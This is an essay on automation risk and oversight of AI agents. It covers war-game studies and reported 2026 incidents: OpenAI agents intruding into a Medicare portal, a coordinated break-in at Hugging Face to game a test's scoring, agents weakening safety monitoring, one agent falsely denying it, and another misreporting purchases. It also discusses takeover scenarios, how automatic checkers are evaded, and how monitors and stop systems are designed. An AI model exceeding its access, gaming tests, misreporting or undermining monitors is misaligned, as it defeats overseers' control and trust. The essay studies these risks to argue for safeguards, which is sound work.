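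The fall in the futures market ended after the exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds. The pause was too short for a committee to review the situation, but it gave buyers a chance to return. Two weeks later the SEC was working with the exchanges on similar pauses, known as circuit breakers, for individual stocks. The first version halted a stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. Exchanges later replaced it with price bands that move with the market. They also tightened the rules for halting all trading, and used them four times in March 2020.

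Circuit breakers respond to prices, so they can miss an error that causes harm without moving prices much. They did not prevent Knight's losses in 2012, when its trading contributed to price moves of more than 10 per cent in only 37 of the 154 stocks involved. They can also add to confusion. On one day in August 2015, exchanges paused trading more than 1,200 times, which made it harder to value funds that held the paused stocks.

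### From flash crash to flash war

Scharre, the former Pentagon official who described the Patriot incidents, uses the flash crash in *Army of None* to explain what he calls a "flash war". In this scenario, two hostile forces deploy autonomous systems close to each other. One system misreads a movement and fires, the other side's system fires back, and the fighting escalates before any leader has decided to go to war.

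Suppose two governments each answer an attack with one and a half times the force. The tenth reply is then nearly 58 times as strong as the original attack. If people take an hour to approve each reply, this takes ten hours, and the governments have time to talk and change how they respond. If software replies in ten seconds without human approval, it takes less than two minutes, which leaves no time for either. Speed alone does not cause this escalation. If each side answered with only 80 per cent of the force, the tenth reply would be about a tenth as strong as the original attack, however fast the systems were.

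Scharre points out that war has no referee who can call a time-out. An exchange can stop every trader at once because they all trade through its computers. Two governments at war would have to agree on a pause, and each would suspect the other of using it to prepare an attack.

After the flash crash, exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but nobody can reverse a missile strike. Market crashes tend to slow because buyers return when shares become cheap enough, whereas a country whose air defences have just collapsed is more likely to attract another attack.

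Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. Trading programs can trade with one another thousands of times a second, whereas weapons have to travel, must be within range and eventually run out. A government can also decide not to respond to an attack. The danger is therefore greatest where automated forces operate close to each other, such as drones or ships in a disputed strait, and smaller between countries whose leaders must still order any wider attack. No flash war is known to have happened.

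### Language models in crisis games

People can also escalate a crisis themselves by following an AI model's advice. The US military has already used a language model to help organise strikes, and officials may ask such models for options in a crisis. Researchers have had models play war games to test what they recommend.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and no model chose any of the eight that involved a concession. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones meant for the battlefield) in 95 per cent of the games.

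In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every time. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won three quarters of them. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so he could not fully separate the effect of the deadline. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini 3 Flash chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 made a lesser nuclear attack or threat, and a random accident that Payne had built into the game escalated it to all-out war.

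Models looked much more restrained in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by CSIS and the company Scale AI. The researchers asked eight models to choose among fixed options in 151 scenarios, varying the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

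Part of the gap between the two studies comes from what they count. Payne's games involved about 31 choices each, and a game counted if it included even one use of nuclear weapons. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. The rest must come from differences in the models, the scenarios or the rules.

The rules of a simulated crisis may affect escalation more than the models do. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports on a border-crisis game in which models set their own aims and described their moves freely. The two sides avoided war, even after one of them received new nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after that side was explicitly told to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which feature of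 their game made the difference.

Small changes to the instructions can also reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) adapted a 14-day game that Rivera and colleagues had used in 2024. All five models in the earlier study were prone to sudden escalation. Adding fewer than 50 words that asked a small model to think about de-escalation before acting reduced its average escalation score by 57 per cent. This result is encouraging, although Elbaum and Panter tested only one model. It also means that whoever writes the instructions can make a strike more or less likely before a commander sees any options.

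The main objection to these experiments is that playing a game differs from making a real decision. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models show how models behave, not how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They add that published writing on nuclear strategy focuses on threats and resolve, so a model trained on it will tend to reproduce them. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) likewise warns that a model's choices reflect its training and instructions. The simulations also put no lives at stake, and Payne says no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

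League and Dawson reply that future decisions will probably come from people and AI working together, so researchers need to know both what the models advise and how readily people accept it. The games test only the advice. The benchmark shows that a human reviewer could receive inconsistent advice. When Jensen and colleagues put the same crisis question to a model five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of questions. For 24 per cent, it sometimes recommended a nuclear threat or strike and sometimes a non-nuclear option. An officer who asks once sees one confident recommendation and has no reason to suspect that asking again could produce a different one. The Senate committee's proposed ban on AI launch decisions would not cover such advice.

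### The same model everywhere

League and Dawson point out that asking one model a question a thousand times does not correct its biases, just as weighing a steak a hundred times does not correct a faulty scale. The same applies when a thousand organisations use copies of one model.

Suppose 100 hospitals each use an agent to order medicines, and each agent fails badly on one day in a hundred. If the failures are unrelated, an average of one hospital's agent fails each day, and that hospital can borrow from its neighbours. More than ten would fail together on fewer than one day in 100 million. Now suppose the agents are copies of one model and always fail on the same days. On one day in a hundred, no hospital can order medicines. The average number of failures is the same, but the hospitals can no longer help one another.

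Ordinary software has already failed this way. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to spend days repairing many of the computers by hand.

Real agents that share a model would not all fail together, because organisations give them different instructions, tools and data. A shared model also lets the supplier correct a fault for every customer at once. But the correction comes after the failure, and a hospital that uses a second copy of the model as a reviewer may get little protection. Anthropic found that its shopkeeping agent and that agent's AI manager had the same weaknesses.

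### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

Knight's staff knew within minutes that something was wrong, whereas OpenAI took about two months to discover that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government website.

On 18 June the model was researching the cost of public healthcare when it reached restricted areas of a service that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that the model obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model had also written files to a government server. OpenAI's published account did not confirm this, and investigators were still examining the claim in late September. OpenAI and the Australian government both said there was no evidence that the model had reached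 patients' records.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion in mid-August while reviewing its agents' earlier activity, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, in an email to a public inbox. Roughly 58 of those days passed before OpenAI knew, and another 26 before it told anyone in the government. Albanese said this had taken "way too long", Kobie reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, and accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

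The government was slow too. Staff read the email the next day but did not notify the country's cyber-security agency until 15 September or contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show further delays and worries among officials.

OpenAI's review followed a more serious incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In August, the evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on a message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Most seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

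By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misconduct by its agents, according to Fortune. ABC News then reported two more, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent falsely denied doing so.

None of these incidents is known to have caused a disaster, and their number is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI has not published how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. But the incidents show that agents sometimes use their access in ways nobody approved, and that even the company running them may not notice for weeks and cannot stop the problem until it does.

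### The slow route

People can lose control without anyone making an obvious mistake. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes one way this could happen, which he calls "going out with a whimper". AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure, such as profits or reported crime, than goals they care about but cannot measure well, such as useful products or real safety. A police force might use AI to reduce the number of crimes people report without making anyone safer. At first, officials notice such failures and adjust the targets. As the systems become more complicated, people find it harder to see what is going wrong, and the institutions they rely on to correct it are also pursuing measurable goals.

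He also describes how the harm could come suddenly. Some AI systems may behave well because this brings them more influence, and training may fail to distinguish them from systems that share their designers' aims. If society becomes unable to run without such systems, a war or natural disaster could make many of them fail or stop cooperating at once. He calls this a "correlated automation failure".

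Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, puts more weight on competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his story, companies automate their management because automated companies make decisions faster and earn more. They increasingly trade with one another, forming a "production web" that can grow without people. Boards cannot follow what their companies do, but have little reason to object while profits rise. By the time people realise that the web is consuming resources they need to live, they depend on it too much to shut it down. This can happen even if no single company or AI system aims for it. Each company has a reason to automate, as in the game in which two companies drop review.

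*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument to governments and culture. It claims that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI can do all this more cheaply, the need disappears, even with every law protecting people still in force.

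AI could make governments depend less on their citizens for tax revenue. The US federal government gets more than four fifths of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes, which fall mostly on people's work. If AI did most of that work, the government would have to tax the AI's owners instead, and would lose less money if citizens went on strike or left. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' consent. Economic and political changes can also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and media that favour more of it, and voters then find it harder to object.

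In all three accounts, individual decisions to delegate can be sensible. A bank that replaces 200 loan officers with an agent may make better and cheaper decisions. Five years later, the officers have other jobs and nobody has trained successors. If the bank then finds a serious fault in the agent, it can stop lending, keep using the agent, or spend a year rebuilding its staff. People may still be in charge under the rules, but taking the decisions back has become very expensive.

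Evidence supports parts of this story. For example, the doctors found fewer growths without AI after they got used to working with it. There is no example of a whole society losing control this way, and the accounts contain no estimate of how likely the full sequence is or when it would happen.

### Can people still intervene?

People may well stop the process before it goes too far, because shareholders own the companies, voters choose governments, and regulators can change the rules. People have done so before. The SEC and the exchanges began planning new circuit breakers within weeks of the flash crash, Amazon restored a second person's approval after an outage, and California tightened its rules on insurance denials.

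But these cases involved visible harm and someone with clear authority to respond. In Critch's story, owners see rising profits instead of an accident. An owner who slows down alone loses business to rivals, and a regulator who slows a whole country may face the same pressure from other countries. Even after a clear warning, an organisation may fix only the immediate fault. Ten months before its disaster, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when staff left test data in a live trading system. Knight fixed that system, but the SEC found that it did not broadly consider whether its other systems might also send mistaken orders.

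Owners of the automated economy might also keep control while everyone else loses it. The claim that humanity as a whole becomes powerless would then be false, but people who own no part of that economy would still be harmed.

Retired people do little paid work, yet in many democracies they receive generous pensions because they vote. They are a good counterexample to the idea that governments neglect people whose work they do not need. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and that governments still need those workers. Nobody knows whether votes would protect people as well if hardly anyone's work were needed.

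Another objection is that useful agents also strengthen oversight. Anthropic's automatic checker caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than human testers did. Agents could compare every order leaving a broker with the orders its customers placed, or search a targeting database for schools. Regulators could use them to read contracts that no human staff would have time to read. If this oversight improves as fast as the agents doing the work, society might understand its institutions better than it does now.

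This is a strong reply to the fast failures, where a checker knows what to look for and can act within seconds. It is weaker against Christiano's slow failure, because people would then rely on AI to judge whether AI was serving them well, and a checker that uses the same flawed measures will miss the same problems. People need ways to find these problems without AI, such as talking to the bank's refused applicants or having staff decide a sample of cases on their own. They also need to be able to act on what they learn. If a bank cannot go a week without using its agents to process loans, its owners can no longer simply switch them off, whoever those owners are.

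## Proposed safeguards and the evidence for them

A bank that wants to be able to switch off its lending agents has to keep paying some loan officers it rarely needs. Other safeguards also cost money or slow work down, so companies under pressure from rivals have a reason to drop them. Human review is one of the most expensive safeguards, and an organisation that can afford only a limited amount has to decide which actions to review.

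### Where to place human review

Suppose an agent proposes an action that has a probability *p* of causing a loss *L*. Without review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. A reviewer who catches a share *d* of harmful actions reduces this to *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*), but the review costs *c*. It therefore pays for itself when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

If one action in 1,000 is harmful and a review costs $2 (two minutes at $60 an hour), the answer depends heavily on what share of harmful actions the reviewer catches. The catch rates below come from Anthropic's experiment with planted commands.

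| Reviewer | Harmful actions caught | Review pays if the possible loss is above |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average tester | 13.6% | $14,700 |
| Tester who has already seen 50 or more prompts | 5% | $40,000 |
| Reviewer as good as the automatic checker | 89% | $2,250 |
| Tester who backs up the checker | 0.6% | $351,000 |

The last row is based on the six commands that testers stopped and the checker missed. The checker costs far less than $2. At one cent per action, it would be worth running when the possible loss exceeds about $11. On these figures, a company should run a checker on almost every action and reserve human review for the few that could do enormous damage. But these rates come from a single experiment, so a company needs to measure its own.

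The possible loss from a purchase can be much larger than its price. A sign-in service might cost $40 a month, but its supplier would hold every customer's login details, and a leak could cost millions. An approval threshold based on price would allow an agent to buy this service without human approval.

The rule compares averages, so it handles rare disasters poorly. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of losing $10 million. The expected loss is $1 per action, so a $2 review costs more than it saves, even if the reviewer catches everything. Yet the company has a 31 per cent chance of suffering a $10 million loss within a year, and that loss may bankrupt it. Reviewing every action would cost $7.3 million a year. The company would do better to prevent the agent from losing so much in one action.

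Applying the rule to each action separately also hides the combined size of losses that share a cause. Knight Capital lost an average of about $115 on each of its unwanted trades, so a typical one would not have qualified for review. But the single installation that caused them put $460 million at risk, so even a slow and expensive check would have paid for itself. People should therefore review anything an automated system will apply repeatedly, such as a software update or the cut-off score for a target list.

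Finally, the catch rate, *d*, is not constant, and reviewing more actions can make a company less safe if it lowers *d*. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a day that could each lose $50,000 and 500 that could each lose $500. If a reviewer sees only the 20 serious ones and catches about 17 per cent of the harmful actions, as testers did early in a session, review costs $40 a day and prevents an average loss of $170. If the same person reviews all 520 and the catch rate falls to 5 per cent, review costs $1,040 a day and prevents an average loss of about $63.

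Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind borrow the management term "span of control" for the number of agents one person can reliably oversee without too much fatigue. They expect this number to vary with the task. People or software can check a mathematical proof or formally verified code with little effort, whereas open-ended research needs either oversight that takes a lot of effort or an agent that has earned a lot of trust.

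In his Modern War Institute article, Michael Santoro argues against last-minute human vetoes, but he conflates two parts of the rule. High stakes strengthen the case for review by increasing *L*, while lack of time weakens it by reducing *d*. The two often coincide in combat, but a planned strike on a building has high stakes and allows days for review, so it is one of the best places to put a human reviewer.

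### Limits on money, access and time

A limit reduces the possible loss even when no one is watching the agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* gives the example of an owner who lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two dates. The owner issues a digital credential that only this agent can use and that expires on the second date.

Limits on access can prevent larger losses than limits on spending. When someone at Anthropic asked a coding agent to set up read-only access to billing data, the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account. In another session, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Anthropic's checker blocked both. If the agents' own accounts had lacked permission for these actions, both attempts would have failed even without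 the checker.

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) also starts from limits on authority. An employee with access to the company's accounts can lose their job or go to court for misusing it, which helps keep them honest. An agent faces no such consequences, so the paper argues that organisations cannot simply give it the access they would give a trusted employee.

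Competition is a moderate threat to limits on agents. A limit barely affects work until the agent reaches it, but then it stops useful work and somebody asks for a higher one. Claude Code's users had set permission rules so broad that the agent could run nearly anything. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, but they apply again when the user leaves that mode. A company could slow the rise in limits by making every increase expire after a month unless someone makes the case for it again.

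### Actions that nobody can undo

Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as sending an email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it.

Organisations can sometimes make an agent's actions reversible, so that people can correct mistakes without approving every action beforehand. A mail server can hold an agent's messages for ten minutes, and a database can keep deleted records for 30 days. This adds some delay and uses some storage, and it works only if someone notices the mistake in time. It doesn't suit actions that must take effect immediately and can't be undone, such as a ship's defence against a missile attack.

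A few actions are dangerous enough to prohibit. Anthropic designed its checker never to let an agent send a company's code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which makes it hard to authorise a leak by accident. Companies can add their own prohibitions.

### Automatic checkers and shared blind spots

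Competition pushes companies towards automatic checkers, which are cheaper than people and let agents work for longer. The risk is that companies will rely on them even for mistakes that automatic checkers cannot catch.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions to see what Anthropic's checker missed. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the checker, and Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The improved version caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the original had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Apollo designed the attacks to defeat the checker, so the miss rate for an agent's ordinary mistakes could be quite different.

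How much a second checker helps depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. If two checkers each miss 7 per cent of attacks and their misses are unrelated, about 0.5 per cent of attacks get past both. If they run on the same model and miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing. Anthropic's shopkeeping agent and its AI manager came closer to the second case. A second checker should therefore use a different model or different evidence, for instance by examining the database after each step instead of the agent's commands. The company can test whether the checkers' misses overlap by counting how many attacks get past both.

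OpenAI tested new monitoring of its internal agents by replaying a small number of tasks in which a model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the improper actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be minor. In one miss, the model explored other machines its user controlled and tried but failed to enter some belonging to other employees. This is weaker evidence than Apollo's results on unseen attacks, because OpenAI already knew about the incidents it replayed.

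Thorough monitoring also takes substantial computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced wider checks on the reasoning of the company's models. These checks use roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models they monitor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. At that rate, a company running its agents on 100 processors would need another 20 to monitor them, which a rival without such monitoring could use for its own agents.

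### Measuring the reviewers

To choose sensibly between human reviewers and automated checkers, an organisation needs to know how many harmful actions each catches. It can measure this by planting harmful actions, as Anthropic did.

A fair test of a reviewer needs more than a handful of planted cases. Someone who catches half of harmful actions will usually catch between 6 and 14 out of 20, or 30% to 70%, which makes them hard to tell apart from someone much better or worse. With 100 planted cases, the usual range narrows to between 40% and 60%. At $2 per review, 100 cases cost $200 per reviewer, plus the work of inventing them. Planting cases may also improve the reviewer's performance, since people miss fewer of the items they are searching for when those items are less rare.

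The planted mistakes must resemble real ones. A reviewer who can spot a command that wipes a disk may still approve a purchase from a supplier that stores data in the wrong country. If the planted mistakes are too easy to recognise, reviewers will learn to catch them rather than real mistakes.

Planted cases also cover only mistakes that somebody has thought of. To find others, an organisation can ask a specialist to re-examine a random sample of approved actions. Auditing 100 approvals at half an hour each takes 50 hours of work a day. If one approval in 1,000 is harmful, the auditors will find one about every ten days at best. Sampling more of the actions that could cause large losses would use their time better.

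Managers may be reluctant to run these tests because a bad result would force them to hire reviewers or slow the agents down. A company can also stop testing without its rivals knowing. Customers and insurers could make it harder to stop by asking for the catch rates before they sign a contract.

### Extending authority on recorded performance

A company could start an agent with little authority and extend it as the agent builds up a good record. The threshold rule shows how good that record has to be. Review stops paying for itself when *p* × *d* falls below *c*/*L*. Because *p* × *d* is the share of reviews in which someone stops a harmful action, the company can measure it by counting those cases, without knowing *p* or *d* separately. If a review costs $2 and the possible loss is $50,000, review pays for itself if it stops at least one harmful action per 25,000 reviews.

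To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is lower than that, the company needs about 75,000 consecutive reviews that catch nothing. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day can reach this in just over a week. One that takes 100 a day needs two years, and its supplier will probably have replaced the underlying model several times by then. Evidence about an old model is only a limited guide to how its successor will behave, so the company should return the agent to an earlier stage after a major update.

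When reviewers go a long time without catching a problem, the agent may be safe, or the reviewers may be approving everything. The review is not worth $2 in either case, but if the reviewers are inattentive, the company needs a better control before it extends the agent's authority. Planting cases that reviewers should reject can show which explanation is right.

Tomašev and colleagues use "trust calibration" to mean trusting an agent as much as its real abilities justify. They note that people can abruptly lose trust in automation after an unexpected error. A company can avoid both excessive trust and a sudden loss of it by deciding beforehand which errors will reduce an agent's authority and by how much. Competition weakens this safeguard, because a rival can get months ahead by skipping the 75,000 reviews.

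### Naming a safety lead

Companies increasingly divide work among teams of agents, and a mistake can then go uncorrected because each agent treats fixing it as another's job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested several remedies. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. In a test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them to meet the safety goal. That would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

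The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager agent divided the program among eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the gap was only about one point. But in a second task, which involved a trade-off between readership and misinformation in a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, 3 points. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from the model's capability or from how well one agent behaves alone.

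Several remedies were unreliable. The gap remained when the programmers reviewed one another's work, even with explicit instructions to look for safety problems, and when every programmer was told that it was personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped only with some models. Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any part of it. In the sepsis task, having a lead raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 points over the ordinary team. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager, and raised the share by 32 points.

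Srinivasan and colleagues found that about three quarters of the improvement from having a lead disappeared once they controlled for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Ordinary teams were less likely to do these things than teams with a lead. The written specification hardly changed these behaviours, and seems to have worked by making the agents more cautious.

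This explanation fitted the news recommender less well, and with one model even the combined remedy left a gap of 8 points. All the models came from Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. The safety lead was an agent, so naming a human lead may not have the same effect. Human organisations have similar problems, though. At Knight, for example, nobody acted on the emails that identified the fault.

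Appointing a lead is easy, but following its decisions may hurt business results. The researchers designed their tasks so that more safety generally meant worse results for the business. A company under pressure could keep the title but remove the lead's power to change the program, and outsiders would see no difference.

### Logs and stop mechanisms

Investigators need a record of what the agent did, which model and rules it was using, what the reviewer saw and how long the review took. The record has to be stored where the agent cannot alter it. Andon's purchasing agent marked items as bought when they were not, and some of OpenAI's agents weakened the system that was monitoring them.

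Logs are cheap and hardly slow an agent down, so competition is not the main obstacle to keeping them. A company may prefer to keep few records because a court could use them against it. A legal duty to keep them, such as the one the Senate committee proposed for the military's target selection, removes that choice. Somebody also has to read the records. OpenAI discovered the intrusion into the Australian government website through its records, but only about two months later.

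A stop mechanism has to work quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt any of the company's research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitor sends Control Room the identification number of the job to be stopped. The next time that job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it does not. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects all requests until Control Room is working again.

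This is a good design, since an agent gains nothing by disabling the stop system. It suits research, where a false alarm wastes some time. A hospital that used the same rule for an agent that orders medicines would also need staff who could take over when the system failed.

The 35 seconds start only after a person or an automated system decides to stop the job. The monitor can pause the most worrying jobs automatically, but for other alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the activity is harmless before the run stops, The Next Web reports. At the rate Knight lost money, 35 seconds would cost about $6 million and 30 minutes about $300 million. Control Room stops the model's output, but this may not stop a program that the agent has already started on another computer.

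An organisation should therefore test the whole sequence. It could give a harmless agent a task that triggers an alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, then measure how long it takes until nothing the agent started is still running. Even a basic test would be progress, because some of the products Staufer and colleagues examined had no documented stop mechanism.

Microsoft AI published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on 14 September and intends it to guide its models from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. THE Journal reported that month that models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task if they could complete it only by working around the rules. The draft describes what Microsoft wants and is not evidence that its models will comply, so a company that adopts such a code still needs an external way to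 stop a model that disobeys.

### Liability and insurance

The safeguards so far depend on a company wanting to protect itself. A company that will pay only a tenth of the damage counts only a tenth of *L* in the threshold rule. For that company, a reviewer as good as the checker would be worth paying for only when the possible loss exceeds $22,500, instead of $2,250. Making the company liable for the whole loss brings the threshold back to $2,250.

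Liability can help in a race because each company pays for its own harm whatever the others do, so it does not need to verify that its rivals are reviewing their agents' actions. It works like the regulator's fine in the game with two companies and has the same weakness, because the victim must discover the harm and trace it to the agent. Liability also cannot deter a company from risking more than it owns, because a start-up worth $10 million loses the same amount whether its agent does $10 million of damage or $1 billion. People harmed in a war can rarely sue the armed force responsible.

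Liability can fall on individuals too. Santoro would hold accountable everyone who designs, buys, tests or deploys a military system, but to different degrees. An engineer who followed proper procedures in good faith would face milder consequences than one who ignored a known fault. This would reduce the temptation to blame whoever approved the last step, if the records show who knew what.

Insurance could deal with part of the bankruptcy problem. If the law required the start-up to insure itself against $1 billion of damage, the insurer would have a reason to inspect the start-up's safeguards. If the insurer charged $20,000 a year for an agent whose actions a person reviews and $100,000 for one without review, a company that saved $50,000 by dropping review would lose $30,000 overall. Rivals and customers could ask to see the insurance certificate, which is easier to check than the review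 itself.

Insurance may make a company less careful unless the company still pays part of each loss. Insurers also have little history to use in pricing rare disasters. They can cover 100 unrelated failures by spreading the cost, but if 100 customers use the same faulty model, all may claim on the same day. Insurers would probably exclude or cap such losses, which matter most for large-scale harm.

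### Outside audits and the White House accord

An outside auditor can give customers and rivals some evidence of what happens inside a company. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord is voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the dates the six agreed in December. The last column below covers what a rival could learn from outside.

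| Deadline | Commitment | What a rival could verify |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | That the team exists, but not its power |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if published |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls | The timetable |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Very little, unless published |
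| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | At most, that it met |

Stan points out that the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract and still have no audit a year later.

It also does not specify who may carry out an audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest, according to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*. She warns that a developer could hire a firm to examine only a narrow set of controls, perhaps ones the firm had helped to design, and customers might mistake a favourable report for a judgment on the whole system. Desai's company sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the omissions are easy to confirm from the list of commitments.

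Competition can also lead auditors to do less thorough work. Suppose one auditor spends 1,000 hours on a developer's controls and charges $300,000, while another spends 100 hours and charges $30,000. If either report satisfies the accord, most developers have a reason to choose the cheaper one. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, makes this argument for common standards, which would protect careful auditors from being undercut.

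Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that who pays an auditor strongly affects how truthful the audit is. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories reduced their pollution. An AI company's controls are harder to check than pollution, but the accord's signatories could adopt the same arrangement.

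Audits also go out of date. Desai describes a new service that combines an ordinary security examination with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes new technical tests every quarter. Quarterly testing is much better than testing once, but a supplier may replace the model several times between tests. An auditor would learn more by planting harmful actions without warning and measuring how many the company's reviewers stop than by reading the company's policies.

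### Incident reports and rules for every rival

Incident reports let companies learn from one another's failures and help insurers set prices. They also put honest companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI, for example, has published cases of misconduct by its agents, but a rival that publishes none may have safer agents or may not have looked for misconduct. Reports would be easier to compare if companies also had to state how many tasks their agents completed and how many of those tasks someone examined.

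The length of a reporting deadline matters less than when it starts. A strict deadline could have made OpenAI tell the Australian government about the intrusion sooner after finding it, but would not have helped OpenAI find it sooner. If the deadline runs only from when a company finds an incident, a company that monitors less will have fewer incidents to report. Companies required to report incidents should therefore also be required to monitor for them.

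A company's promise to restrain itself is the easiest safeguard to abandon. In its framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its highest level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some AI safety experts thought the company might already have crossed that threshold. The EU's AI Act requires leading developers to have a policy of this kind, but OpenAI chose this particular pledge and decides when a model has reached that level. Rivals may also see no reason to follow. According to The Next Web, Anthropic did not think it needed to pause when OpenAI paused some of its training in August.

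A law that binds every competitor removes the advantage of dropping a safeguard first. In a policy statement, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and supported California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* adds that developers should have to document their safeguards before continuing any major training run in which models learn by trial and error. It describes full safety cases, the detailed arguments used in aviation and nuclear power to show that a system is safe, as a goal OpenAI has not yet reached.

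Large companies may welcome such rules partly because they can afford them more easily than small ones can. This is a reason to adjust the requirements to the size of the risk, as Desai also recommends, rather than abandon the rules. A bigger problem is that a duty to review can produce more signatures like those of Cigna's doctors. A law would be easier to enforce if it required results inspectors can measure, such as the share of planted harmful actions a company stops or the time it takes to halt an agent. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets no such figures.

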